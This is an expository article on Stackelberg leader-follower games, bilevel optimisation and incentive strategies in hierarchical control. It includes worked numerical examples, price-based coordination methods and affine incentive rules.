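# Stackelberg Games and Incentive Design in Hierarchical Control

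## What is a leader-follower game, and why did control engineers adopt it?

A leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, is a mathematical model of two decision makers with different aims. The leader announces its policy first and must keep to it. The follower sees the policy and then does whatever best serves its own aims. The model is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it in 1934 to describe competition between a dominant firm and a smaller rival. In the early 1970s it entered control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to make a system behave as desired by adjusting its inputs. Control theorists wanted to model hierarchies in which a supervisor sits above units with their own goals. The supervisor cannot dictate what the units do, but its policy changes which actions benefit them. Incentive design means choosing a policy with that effect in mind.

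Basar and Cruz (1981), in *Concepts and Methods in Multi-Person Coordination and Control*, give the example of a town on a river lined with chemical plants that discharge waste with little or no treatment. The town does not run the plants, but it can measure the river and announce a subsidy for treating waste or a penalty for failing to. The managers of each plant will find the cheapest way to respond to whatever the town announces, so the town has to anticipate their response when it chooses its scheme.

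### The leader's problem

Write $u_L$ for the leader's action and $u_F$ for the follower's. Each player has a cost function, a number it tries to make small: $J_L(u_L, u_F)$ for the leader and $J_F(u_L, u_F)$ for the follower. Both costs may depend on both actions. The follower's best response to an announced $u_L$ is the $u_F$ that makes $J_F$ smallest while $u_L$ stays put. The leader knows $J_F$, so it can work out the best response to every action it might announce, and it picks the action whose consequences it likes most:

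$$\min_{u_L} \; J_L(u_L, u_F^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_F^* \in \arg\min_{u_F} J_F(u_L, u_F).$$

Here "arg min" means the choice, or set of choices, at which the minimum occurs. The follower's optimisation is a constraint within the leader's. The solution is the ordinary Stackelberg solution, the best the leader can do by committing to a fixed action. Mathematicians call the study of such nested problems bilevel optimisation. Salas (2025) points out in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* that the whole problem can also be read as the leader's alone, with $J_F$ as the leader's model of how the follower will react.

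The follower needs to know only its own cost function and the leader's announcement. The leader needs to know both cost functions and be able to solve the nested problem, which is NP-hard even when every cost and constraint is linear. This means that nobody knows a method that solves all large cases in reasonable time.

### A worked example

Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, use a case small enough to solve by hand. Each action is a single number, positive or negative, and the costs are

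$$J_L = (u_F - 5)^2 + u_L^2, \qquad J_F = u_L^2 + u_F^2 - u_L u_F.$$

The leader wants the follower at 5 and its own action at 0. The follower prefers to stay near 0, but the term $-u_L u_F$ rewards it for moving in the same direction as the leader. Setting the derivative of $J_F$ with respect to $u_F$ to zero gives $2u_F - u_L = 0$, so the best response is $u_F = u_L/2$.

Suppose first that neither player can commit and the two choose simultaneously. The natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing only its own action. The leader cannot influence $u_F$, so it can reduce only the $u_L^2$ term of its cost, and it picks $u_L = 0$. The follower's best response is $u_F = 0$, and the leader's cost is 25.

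If the leader commits first, it can substitute the follower's best response into its own cost, which becomes $(u_L/2 - 5)^2 + u_L^2$. The minimum is at $u_L = 2$, and the follower responds with $u_F = 1$. The leader's cost is then $16 + 4 = 20$. Moving its own action off zero adds 4 to this cost, but bringing the follower one step closer to 5 reduces it by 9.

If the leader controlled both players, it would choose $(0, 5)$ and its cost would be zero. This pair is the leader's optimum, which much of the literature calls the team optimum. The leader cannot reach it merely by announcing $u_L = 0$, because the follower would then also choose 0.

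| Situation | $u_L$ | $u_F$ | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Ordinary Stackelberg solution | 2 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Leader's optimum | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

Commitment could not have hurt the leader here, because it could have announced 0 and obtained the simultaneous outcome. The same argument works for any one-shot game with a simultaneous equilibrium in which the follower has a single best response. But the leader gains only if it is bound by its announcement. Once the follower has settled at 1, the leader could lower its cost to 16 by returning to 0, and a follower that expected this would have stayed at 0. No fixed action can bring the leader's cost below 20. The cost would be 0 at $(0, 5)$, but every response to a fixed action lies on the line $u_F = u_L/2$, which does not pass through that point. A leader that ties its action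 to the follower's choice can reach points off that line.

Both players in this example would rather lead. If they swapped roles, the former follower would commit to 0 and reduce its cost from 3 to 0, while the former leader's cost would return to 25. This preference does not hold in every game. Nobody wants to announce first in rock-paper-scissors, and Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, observed that a would-be leader may prefer to follow, in which case it would reveal enough about itself for the other player to lead. Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) recall an example by Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz of a game with many stages in which leading afresh at each stage does not necessarily leave the leader better off.

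### When the follower does not care

The follower above always has exactly one best reply. Often a follower has several, and then the leader's problem as written is ambiguous, because the follower is indifferent between them while the choice may matter a great deal to the leader.

In an example from Salas, the leader picks a number $x$ and has cost $|x| + y$. The follower then picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $-xy$. If $x$ is negative, the follower chooses $y = 0$, and if $x$ is positive, it chooses $y = 1$. At $x = 0$ the follower's cost is zero for every $y$, so the leader's cost could be anything from 0 to 1.

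The optimistic convention settles the matter by assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the pessimistic one by assuming that it breaks them against the leader. With $R(u_L)$ for the set of best responses, the two problems are

$$\min_{u_L} \; \min_{u_F \in R(u_L)} J_L(u_L, u_F) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{u_L} \; \sup_{u_F \in R(u_L)} J_L(u_L, u_F),$$

where "sup" stands for the worst value over the set. Textbooks such as *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also use the names "strong" and "weak" Stackelberg game for the optimistic and pessimistic versions. In Salas's example the optimistic leader announces 0 and expects to pay 0. The pessimistic leader has no exact solution at all. Announcing 0 may cost it 1, announcing −0.01 costs 0.01, announcing −0.001 costs less still, and however close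 it goes there is always something slightly better.

*Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) notes that most work on bilevel optimisation takes the optimistic view, and it treats the optimistic and pessimistic conventions as extremes with more realistic assumptions in between. Convenience is surely part of the reason for the preference. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that the optimistic problem can be reduced to a single level under suitable convexity conditions, whereas the pessimistic problem adds a third level, which searches the follower's equally good responses for the one worst for the leader.

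Control theorists tended to assume the worst case instead. *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (Leitmann, 1978) defined a strategy that limits the leader's cost whichever best response the follower picks, and *Team-Optimal Closed-Loop Stackelberg Strategies in Hierarchical Control Problems* (Basar and Olsder, 1980) included the same worst case in its definition. This seems the sounder approach for a supervisor responsible for the whole system, because a follower that is indifferent between several responses has no reason to pick the one that is best for the leader.

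The choice of convention matters more when the leader cannot break the tie itself. In the Russian literature, the optimistic assumption is called the "benevolence hypothesis". Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, notes that an arbitrarily small bonus makes this assumption unnecessary in incentive problems, because it turns the follower's indifference into a preference. Salas's leader does much the same by announcing −0.001 instead of 0. If the leader's action does not affect how the follower ranks the tied replies, the leader cannot break the tie this way, and the two conventions can give very different answers.

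### From duopoly to dynamic control

Von Stackelberg started from Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which two firms make the same good at the same unit cost, the price falls as their total output rises, and each firm chooses its output taking the other's as given. Von Stackelberg let one firm, the leader, know how the other, the follower, would respond. Salas works out both versions for a price that falls linearly with total output. For example, if the first unit sells for 12 more than it costs to make and each extra unit lowers the price by 1, each firm in Cournot's version makes 4 units and earns a profit of 16. In von Stackelberg's version, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower makes 3 and earns 9.

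The leader raises its output because it knows the follower will cut its own by half a unit for each unit the leader adds. The follower behaves just as it did in Cournot's model, taking the other firm's output as given. In a comment on the English translation of von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, the economist Eric Maskin remarked that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years. That concept requires each player's plan to remain its best choice from every point the game could reach.

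Control theory had developed around a single decision maker with a single objective, an assumption that Basar and Cruz thought unlikely to hold in large systems. Leader-follower games came to control from economics largely through the University of Illinois. There, Chen (1971), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games with Biased Information Patterns and Different Intervals of Play*, studied continuous-time games between players who know different amounts. Chen and Cruz (1972), in *Stackelburg solution for two-person games with biased information patterns*, then extended von Stackelberg's idea from one-off decisions to dynamic games. They thought the strategy reasonable when one player knows both cost functions and the other knows only its own. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, added that a player might also dominate because it computes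 its strategy faster, or because it is bigger or stronger.

In a dynamic game, a controller can fix a whole schedule of inputs in advance (open-loop control) or announce a rule that sets each input from the current state of the system (feedback control). In ordinary optimal control, with one decision maker and no surprises, the two lead to the same path. Chen and Cruz found that they can lead to different paths in a Stackelberg game. Simaan and Cruz studied the feedback case and reported that such controls were difficult to determine.

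Parallel work was under way in Moscow. Novikov recounts that Yuri Germeier, at the Computing Center of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, formulated von Stackelberg's game rigorously and compared what the first player could secure in it and in other hierarchical games. In 1971, a year before Chen and Cruz, Germeier published a theorem on the version in which the first player's strategy is a function of the second player's choice.

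### A room that reads the thermostat's manual

Before control engineers adopted leader-follower games, they could assume that a system responds to an input in the same way whatever rule chose that input. A thermostat's designer, for example, can measure once how quickly a room warms for each kilowatt of heat and how quickly it cools, then use those measurements to compare all the candidate rules.

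A follower with its own objective responds to the leader's policy as well as to the input. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott argued that economic planning is a game against rational agents and that treating it as a game against nature is a mistake. Cruz had already suggested the Stackelberg model for economic planning, with the government as leader and the private sector as follower. The government then has to consider how its policy rules will change the decision rules of firms and households.

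In the worked example, as long as the leader announces only a number, the follower behaves like a passive device that halves its input. An engineer who had never heard of game theory could measure that response and arrive at the same answer of 2. But suppose the leader announces that it will play whatever the follower plays plus 1. A passive device would still settle at $u_F = 1$ and $u_L = 2$. The follower, which can work out the result of each of its choices, instead plays $u_F = -1/2$ and cuts its cost from 3 to 0.75. The engineer could predict this from data on responses to fixed numbers only by using the data to work out what the follower was trying to minimise.

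In that last case the leader acts second, but it is still the leader. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, insisted that the leader is the player who announces its strategy first, regardless of who acts first. They distinguished a normal version of the game, in which the leader also acts first; a reversed version, in which it acts after seeing what the follower has done; and a simultaneous version, in which neither sees the other's action. Announcing and acting are hard to tell apart in the duopoly, because there the leader's announcement and action are the same thing, a quantity of goods. They are easier to tell apart when an electricity company publishes its tariff in January and sends the bills in December. The households act first, by using electricity throughout the year, but they are followers because the company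 announced the tariff before they used any.

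## How can a supervisor coordinate subsystems that have local goals?

Control theorists were already studying supervision when Stackelberg games reached the field. In 1970 Mihajlo Mesarovic, Donald Macko and Yasuhiko Takahara, of Case Western Reserve University, published *Theory of Hierarchical, Multilevel Systems*. They studied how a coordinator could get several local controllers, each with its own goal, to solve a shared problem when each has only part of the information about it. In *Control and Coordination in Hierarchical Systems* (1980), Findeisen, Bailey and colleagues credit the book with laying the foundations of the subject.

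The theory divides a large process, such as a chemical plant, into parts that are coupled because the output of one is an input to another. Each part has a local controller that minimises a local cost function, and only the local controllers can act on the process. A coordinator above them can change what they assume about the rest of the process, or what they minimise, but it does not override their decisions, as Findeisen stressed in *Hierarchical Control Systems* (1978). Findeisen gave practical reasons for building a system this way: communication is slow or costly, any single decision maker has limited capacity, and a divided system may survive the breakdown of one unit.

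### Coordinability

Local controllers that ignore one another usually will not solve the overall problem. The system is coordinable if the coordinator has some setting at which the local solutions together solve the overall problem. Takahara and Mesarovic (1969) defined the term in much this way in *Coordinability of dynamic systems*.

The coordinator also needs a way to recognise the right setting. In a paper for *Control of Large Scale Systems* (1969), a volume from the Warsaw congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, Mesarovic, Macko and Takahara proposed tests that a coordinator can run without solving the overall problem, such as checking whether its predictions came true. They called a test applicable if any setting that passes it achieves the overall optimum. Coordinability also requires that at least one setting passes. The hierarchy would serve no purpose if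 the coordinator solved the whole problem itself and sent down the answers, so the designer must find a much simpler problem for the coordinator that still leads to the same solution.

### Predicting the interactions

In the interaction prediction method, the coordinator predicts what each subsystem will receive from the others and sends the prediction to that subsystem's local controller. Each controller takes the prediction as fixed and minimises its own cost. The coordinator then compares its predictions with the interactions that these choices would produce, corrects the predictions, and repeats the cycle until the two agree.

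Agreement does not always mean success. One of the examples in the IFAC paper is a process with two parts. Controller $i$ chooses an action $m_i$, and the outputs are

$$y_1 = 2m_1 + u_1, \qquad y_2 = 2m_2 - u_2,$$

where $u_1 = y_2$ is what part 1 receives from part 2, and $u_2 = y_1$ is what part 2 receives from part 1. Each local cost is $m_i^2 + (y_i - 1)^2$, so each controller tries to bring its output close to 1 with little effort. The overall cost is the sum of the two.

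The coordinator's predictions are correct at $u_1 = 8/13$ and $u_2 = 12/13$. The controllers then choose $m_1 = 2/13$ and $m_2 = 10/13$, at a total cost of about 0.77, but $m_1 = 0$ and $m_2 = 2/3$ would cost only about 0.67. Each controller accounts for the input it receives but ignores how its own output affects the other part, as players do at a Nash equilibrium. The test is therefore not applicable with these local costs. Engineers commonly repair the method by sending a price with each prediction, so that each part's cost includes its effect on the others.

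### Balancing demands with prices

In the interaction balance method, the coordinator uses only prices. It sets a price for each interaction, which counts as a cost to the part that receives it and as income to the part that supplies it. Each local controller chooses its own action and requests an input from the other parts. The coordinator compares these requests with what the other parts would supply, raises the price of whatever is short, lowers the price of whatever is in surplus, and has the controllers choose again. Findeisen compares this to the "tâtonnement" of classical economics, in which somebody outside the market calls out prices until supply meets demand.

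In the two-part process, the requests balance when part 2's output has a price of zero and part 1's output has a price of −2/3. Because the second price is negative, part 1 pays part 2 for the trouble that part 1's output causes. The controllers then choose $m_1 = 0$ and $m_2 = 2/3$, which is the overall optimum.

The method is easiest to follow when the parts are linked only by a shared resource. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, give an example with one unit of a resource and two subsystems. Subsystem $i$ has cost $(z_i - 1)^2$, where $z_i$ is its share, so each would ideally have the whole unit. The coordinator announces a price $\lambda$, and each subsystem minimises

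$$(z_i - 1)^2 + \lambda z_i.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a demand of $z_i = 1 - \lambda/2$. The coordinator then changes the price in proportion to the excess demand:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \gamma\,(z_1 + z_2 - 1).$$

With a step size $\gamma$ of 1/2 and a starting price of zero, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Price | Demand of each subsystem | Total demand | Excess |
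|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.5625 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.9375 | 0.5313 | 1.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Each round halves the excess. As the price approaches 1, each subsystem's share approaches half the resource, and the total cost, excluding price terms, approaches 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest possible. The coordinator can do this without seeing any cost function, but it has to choose a suitable step size. If $\gamma$ is above 2, the price overshoots by more each round.

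In every round before convergence, the subsystems ask for more of the resource than is available, so the coordinator has to run the rounds on paper or on a computer model before anyone draws on it. It cannot find the price just by watching the real system. Findeisen and colleagues point out that in a working electricity grid the power produced matches the load at any price, so there is no imbalance to correct. They suggest comparing the measured flow with the model's optimal flow and adjusting the price until the two agree.

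The price method needs each price to produce one definite demand. Strictly convex local costs, whose graphs curve upwards and so have only one lowest point, ensure this if the equations linking inputs to outputs are linear. Findeisen and colleagues note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that many real systems respond predictably without them. Without the curvature, the method can fail. Suppose each of two subsystems had cost $-z_i$, with $z_i$ between 0 and 1. Total demand would be 2 at any price below 1 and 0 at any price above 1. At a price of exactly 1, both subsystems would be indifferent, and nothing would make their demands add up to 1.

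The overall cost must also be the sum of the local costs. Findeisen and colleagues describe an ammonia plant that did not meet this condition, so its coordinator would have had to directly prescribe the quantities passing between the parts. There were about 40 of these quantities but only 22 control variables in the entire plant, so the two-level problem was harder than the original until the engineers found that only five of the quantities were essential.

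### When a subsystem owns its goal

Findeisen and colleagues thought it mattered little whether the local decision makers were computers or people, as long as they decided rationally. They also assumed that improving one part's performance, with the others unchanged, improves the whole, and wrote that this "eliminates gamelike situations among decision makers". But in the shared-resource example, the assumption holds because the overall cost is a plain sum, yet the two subsystems still compete for the same unit. The designer prevents a game by writing the local goals, adding the price as a term in each controller's program, which does nothing but minimise the total.

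A Stackelberg follower has its own goal before the leader announces anything. *Stackelberg Strategies and Incentives in Multiperson Deterministic Decision Problems* (Zheng, Basar and Cruz, 1984) considers a company whose headquarters steers its divisions through policies on budgets, rewards and penalties. A division head who receives a price from headquarters can work out how their reply will change the next price.

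Suppose subsystem 1 still has cost $(z_1 - 1)^2$ but reports its demand as $2 - \lambda/2$, as if it needed two units. The price settles at 2, where subsystem 1 gets the whole resource and subsystem 2 gets none. Subsystem 1's cost falls from 0.25 to zero, subsystem 2's rises from 0.25 to 1, and the total doubles. The coordinator sees no sign of the misreport, because the demands still add up to 1.

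Subsystem 1 gains by overstating here because the price is used only in the calculation and never charged. If it had to pay the price, getting the whole unit would cost it 2, whereas reporting honestly would cost it 0.75 (0.25 for the shortfall and 0.5 for the resource). It would then do better to understate. Tanaka and colleagues show that if subsystem 1 asks for 1/3 in every round, the price settles at 2/3 and its cost, including payment, falls to 2/3. The total cost, excluding payments, rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. Misreporting therefore does much less damage in this example when the price is charged, but subsystem 1 still gains by it.

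The companion paper *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (2013) calls a subsystem that does this a Stackelberg leader, because the price responds to its quantity. By the definition used so far, the coordinator is still the leader, but a follower can exploit the rule that the coordinator has announced for changing the price.

A subsystem that has to pay has no reason to misreport if it is too small to affect the price. For users whose reports do affect the price, honesty is optimal only if the resource is in oversupply or the user cannot afford any of it, according to a general result in *Network Utility Maximization based on Incentive Mechanism for Truthful Reporting* (2019). Misreporting also arises in predictive control, where controllers repeatedly plan a short way ahead. In *Detection and Mitigation of Corrupted Information in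 Distributed Model Predictive Control*, Nogueira, Bourdais and Guéguen (2022) modelled a selfish subsystem in a resource-sharing scheme and designed a defence against it. Tanaka and colleagues instead designed taxes that reward honest replies.

### Longer chains of command

In 2004 Nancy Leveson of MIT published STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a safety engineering model that treats an accident as a failure of control in a hierarchy of many levels. A typical STAMP diagram runs from a legislature through a regulator and a company's management to the operators and the physical plant. Each level imposes safety constraints on the one below and receives reports back. To do this, it needs a model of the lower level's state and how that level will react. Many accidents happen because this model has become inaccurate. Leveson's lower levels include people who adapt, and she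 warns that organisations under cost pressure drift towards danger, so an analyst can include a subordinate that anticipates its controller. But the analyst has to think of this possibility unaided, because STAMP does not give the lower level a cost function or work out its best response. For example, it does not calculate what a plant manager will do after learning how the inspector chooses which sites to visit.

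Game theorists do make that calculation, and with three levels they make it twice, because the middle player is a follower of the player above and a leader to the player below. For example, a third firm could join von Stackelberg's duopoly, with the same demand and costs as in the earlier example. The bottom firm sees what the other two will produce and maximizes its profit by making half the additional output that would bring the price down to cost. The middle firm takes the top firm's output as given and anticipates the bottom firm's response, while the top firm anticipates both responses. Solving from the bottom up gives outputs of 6, 3 and 1.5 for the top, middle and bottom firms, and profits of 9, 4.5 and 2.25. The top firm makes the same 6 units as it did with one follower but earns half as much.

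In an organisation with three levels, the top player has to predict how the middle level will use its influence over the bottom. Xiang and Shi (2024), in *Three-Level Multi-Leader-Follower Incentive Stackelberg Differential Game with H∞ Constraint*, model a company with one decision maker at the top, two managers in the middle and three people at the bottom who carry out the work. The top player sets incentives for both lower levels, the managers set incentives for the bottom level, and the bottom level only responds. All of them face an outside disturbance, and their strategies allow for the worst case.

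Xiang and Shi derive conditions under which these incentives bring the whole company to the leader's optimum, even though each of the five followers minimises its own cost. The result holds for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and the leader needs every player's cost function to calculate the incentives. The incentives also depend on the company's initial state, so the leader would have to recalculate them for a different one.

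## How can a rule that reacts to the follower's choice produce the leader's best outcome?

In the worked example, the leader's best outcome is $u_L = 0$ and $u_F = 5$, which no fixed action by the leader can achieve. The leader can do better by announcing in advance a function $u_L = \gamma(u_F)$ that specifies its response to each action the follower might take. Control theorists call such a function an incentive strategy. A fixed action is the special case in which $\gamma$ is constant, so allowing other functions cannot make the leader worse off.

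The leader would have great trouble comparing all possible functions. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016) proved in *Optimal Affine Leader Functions in Reverse Stackelberg Games* that the general problem is at least strongly NP-hard, so it stays hard even when all its numbers are small. Control theorists long thought that even the version with linear dynamics and quadratic costs was difficult. Around 1979, three groups solved that version independently, and to general surprise their solutions reached the leader's optimum. Ho and colleagues thought the techniques looked "specialized and magical", and explained the simple idea behind them.

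### Working backwards from the target

Their method has three steps. The leader first finds its optimum, the pair $(\bar u_L, \bar u_F)$ that minimises $J_L$, and takes this as the target. It then works out how the follower would respond to a candidate rule $\gamma$, by minimising $J_F(\gamma(u_F), u_F)$ over $u_F$. Finally, it looks for a rule that satisfies

$$\gamma(\bar u_F) = \bar u_L \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arg\min_{u_F} J_F(\gamma(u_F), u_F) = \bar u_F.$$

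The first condition makes the rule pass through the target, and the second makes the target the follower's best response. A rule that meets both conditions is optimal for the leader, because no rule can reduce the leader's cost below the minimum found in the first step.

A problem is incentive-controllable if such a rule exists. Ho and colleagues call it linearly incentive-controllable if the rule can be a straight line. The second and third steps work for any target, so a leader that cannot induce its optimum can try a less ambitious target.

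### The crude threat

The simplest rule is a threat. The leader plays $\bar u_L$ if the follower complies and something painful if it does not. In the worked example, the follower's cost is $J_F = u_L^2 + u_F^2 - u_L u_F$, which comes to 25 at the target. Suppose the leader announces that it will play 0 if the follower plays 5, and 6 otherwise. A follower that deviates then has cost

$$36 + u_F^2 - 6u_F = (u_F - 3)^2 + 27,$$

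which is never below 27. The follower therefore complies and pays 25.

Zheng and colleagues stated the general condition: a threat works if, for every deviation, the leader has some action that leaves the follower worse off than at the target. They also proved that this condition always holds if $J_F$ is continuous and strictly convex in both actions together and the leader's action has no limits. The proof, by contradiction, uses the set of action pairs at which $J_F$ is no higher than at the target, plotted with $u_F$ on the horizontal axis and $u_L$ on the vertical. If the leader could not punish some deviation, this set would contain the entire vertical line through that deviation. Because the set is closed and convex, it would then also contain the vertical line through each of its other points, including the target. The target would therefore lie midway between two other points in the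 set. By strict convexity, $J_F$ at the target would be lower than the larger of its values at those two points, which contradicts the fact that neither value is higher than $J_F$ at the target.

The leader needs a wide enough range of actions. If $u_L$ had to stay between −4 and 4 in the worked example, the follower could keep its cost to at most 16 by playing 0, so no rule would induce it to play 5.

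Threats have practical drawbacks too. If the follower did deviate to 3, the leader would have to play 6 at a cost of 40, twice its cost in the ordinary Stackelberg solution, and Ho and colleagues warned that followers may not believe a threat that hurts the leader. The penalty also does not depend on the size of the deviation. If a follower aimed for 5 but played 4.99, its cost would jump from 25 to about 31. Basar (1989) looked for smooth policies instead of such threats.

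### Punishing in proportion

An affine incentive changes the leader's action in proportion to the follower's deviation:

$$u_L = \bar u_L + B\,(u_F - \bar u_F).$$

Only the slope $B$ remains to be chosen. When the follower raises $u_F$ slightly, its cost changes directly, and also indirectly because $u_L$ moves by $B$ times as much. At the follower's best response the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{\partial J_F}{\partial u_F} + B\,\frac{\partial J_F}{\partial u_L} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = -\frac{\partial J_F/\partial u_F}{\partial J_F/\partial u_L},$$

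with both derivatives taken at the target.

In the worked example, $\partial J_F/\partial u_F = 2u_F - u_L = 10$ and $\partial J_F/\partial u_L = 2u_L - u_F = -5$, so $B = 2$. This gives the rule in Groot and colleagues' version of the example, $u_L = 2u_F - 10$. Putting it into the follower's cost gives

$$(2u_F - 10)^2 + u_F^2 - (2u_F - 10)u_F = 3(u_F - 5)^2 + 25,$$

which is smallest at $u_F = 5$.

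| Follower plays | Rule gives $u_L$ | Follower's cost | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 100 | 125 |
| 1 | −8 | 73 | 80 |
| 3 | −4 | 37 | 20 |
| 4 | −2 | 28 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 28 | 5 |

The leader's cost falls from 20 in the ordinary Stackelberg solution to 0, while the follower's rises from 3 to 25. In the model, the follower cannot refuse this arrangement, though a real follower might well do so. If the follower chooses 4.99, its cost is now 25.0003 and the leader's is 0.0005.

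The slope has to be right. With a slope of 1, the follower would settle at 2.5, and the leader's cost would be 12.5. A slope of 3 is too steep. Because the follower benefits when the leader's action rises along with its own, it would overshoot to about 5.36, and the leader's cost would be about 1.28.

### The tangent line

The same calculation can be shown geometrically. The curve through the target on which the follower's cost equals 25 is an ellipse, and the follower's cost is lower everywhere inside it. The leader's rule is a line, and the follower can pick any point on it. If the line cut through the ellipse, the follower would pick a point inside. The line must therefore be the tangent at the target, $u_F = 5$, $u_L = 0$, which touches the ellipse only there and has slope 2.

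A vertical tangent cannot serve as a rule, because it gives many values of $u_L$ for one value of $u_F$ and none for the rest. This happens when $\partial J_F/\partial u_L = 0$ at the target. Zheng and colleagues therefore guaranteed an affine rule when $J_F$ is smooth and strictly convex and this derivative is not zero. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012) showed in *Existence Conditions for an Optimal Affine Leader Function in the Reverse Stackelberg* that the derivative condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and that only the set of points inside the curve has to be convex, with a boundary that curves at the target.

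Suppose the leader in the worked example wanted $u_F = 5$ with $u_L = 2.5$. When the follower plays 5, its cost is lowest if the leader plays 2.5, so a small change in $u_L$ hardly affects that cost. But a small cut in $u_F$ lowers the follower's cost by 7.5 per unit, and no rule with a finite slope at the target can offset that. A threat still works, and so does a suitable curved rule, but the curve would have to be infinitely steep at the target. To deter a deviation of 0.01, the leader would have to move its own action by about 0.27.

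If the two players have several actions each, $B$ becomes a matrix and the condition becomes

$$B^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{u_L} J_F + \nabla_{u_F} J_F = 0,$$

where each gradient $\nabla$ lists the derivatives of $J_F$ with respect to that player's actions. There is one equation for each of the follower's actions. If the leader has more than one action, it has more unknowns than equations, and many matrices will do. It can then use the freedom for something else, such as making the rule less sensitive to errors.

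Followers' costs are not always smooth or convex. If the boundary has a corner at the target, many lines can touch it there, so the leader can usually choose from a range of slopes. Groot and colleagues found that if the target lies in a dent in the boundary, a leader with a single action has no affine rule that achieves the target. A leader with two or more actions may still have one, because in more dimensions a line can pass through the dent without touching the set anywhere else.

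### A follower that does not care

This works only if the leader's action affects the follower's cost. If that cost were just $u_F^2$, the follower would play 0 whatever the leader announced. A leader committed to $u_L = 2u_F - 10$ would then have to play −10 and incur a cost of 125, whereas its cost would have been only 25 if it had announced 0.

Near-indifference is also expensive. In an example from Ho and colleagues, restated in costs, the follower's expected cost is

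$$J_F = 2u_F^2 + (1 - x)u_F - h\,u_L,$$

where $x$ is a random quantity that both players observe and $h$ is what each unit of the leader's action is worth to the follower. The leader wants the follower to play $u_F = x$. The gradient condition gives a slope of $(1 + 3x)/h$. If $x = 1$, the slope is 4 when $h = 1$, and 400 when $h = 0.01$. At $h = 0$ no slope works.

### A tariff with a fixed charge

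Most people care about money, which is one reason payments are convenient incentives. Ho and colleagues applied the three steps to electricity pricing, with a monopoly power company as leader and its customers, treated as one, as follower. The company announces a tariff $r(q)$, the bill for using $q$ units. Generation costs it $\tfrac12 cq^2$, its capacity is $\bar q$, and a regulator limits its profit to $k$ per unit sold. The customer's benefit, before paying, is

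$$\tfrac{s}{2}\left[\hat q^2 - (\hat q - q)^2\right],$$

so an extra unit is worth $s(\hat q - q)$, and at $\hat q$ the customer wants no more.

The company would most like to sell all its capacity and earn the maximum permitted profit, $k\bar q$, which requires a bill of $k\bar q + \tfrac12 c\bar q^2$. The customer will buy electricity until an extra unit is worth only what it costs. To make the customer stop at $\bar q$, the company sets the unit price at $p = s(\hat q - \bar q)$. A fixed charge $F$ then brings the bill to the required total:

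$$F = k\bar q + \tfrac12 c\bar q^2 - p\,\bar q.$$

Take $s = 1$, $\hat q = 10$, $\bar q = 8$, $c = 0.5$ and $k = 1$. The unit price is 2, and the bill at full capacity has to be 24, so the fixed charge is 8. As an affine incentive, the tariff is $24 + 2(q - 8)$, which is the bill at the target plus 2 for each unit above it. The customer uses 8 units and is 24 better off than with no electricity, while the company earns its permitted 8. If capacity were only 4, the unit price would rise to 6 and the fixed charge would be −16. The high price would ration the electricity, and the profit limit would require the company to return much of the money.

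Ho and colleagues set out to explain declining block rates, in which the price per unit falls in steps as consumption rises. Any tariff with the right total charge and unit price at $\bar q$ could work. But when the unit price falls with consumption, the customer's net benefit can have more than one peak, so the company has to check that the highest is at $\bar q$. With a fixed charge and a single unit price, the net benefit has only one peak.

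### Several stages

When a game has many stages, the leader's action at one stage can depend on what the follower did earlier. Zheng and colleagues first let the leader observe the follower's action within each stage and announce a new rule at each stage. They solve this game backward from the last stage, which for any given state is a one-shot game of the kind already described. Its solution gives each player's cost from that state onward. Adding these future costs to the costs of the previous stage turns that stage into a one-shot game too, and the same step is repeated back to the first stage. If the follower's combined cost is strictly convex at every stage, the leader can induce its target at every stage. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, affine rules are enough.

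In other settings, the leader commits to its whole policy at the start and learns of the follower's actions only after they are taken. It may not observe them directly, but if it knows the dynamics, it can often infer them from changes in the state. Ho and colleagues note that the leader can then punish a deviation for one stage, two stages, or the rest of the game.

A leader that reacts late cannot answer the follower's final move. For an affine rule, Zheng and colleagues therefore require that as long as the follower's remaining actions can change the follower's cost at the target, the leader has later actions that can change that cost too. Their numerical example meets this requirement by letting only the leader act at the last stage.

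The continuous-time version appears in a survey by Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II*:

$$u_L(t) = \bar u_L(t) + \int_{0}^{t} R(t,\tau)\,\big(u_F(\tau) - \bar u_F(\tau)\big)\,d\tau.$$

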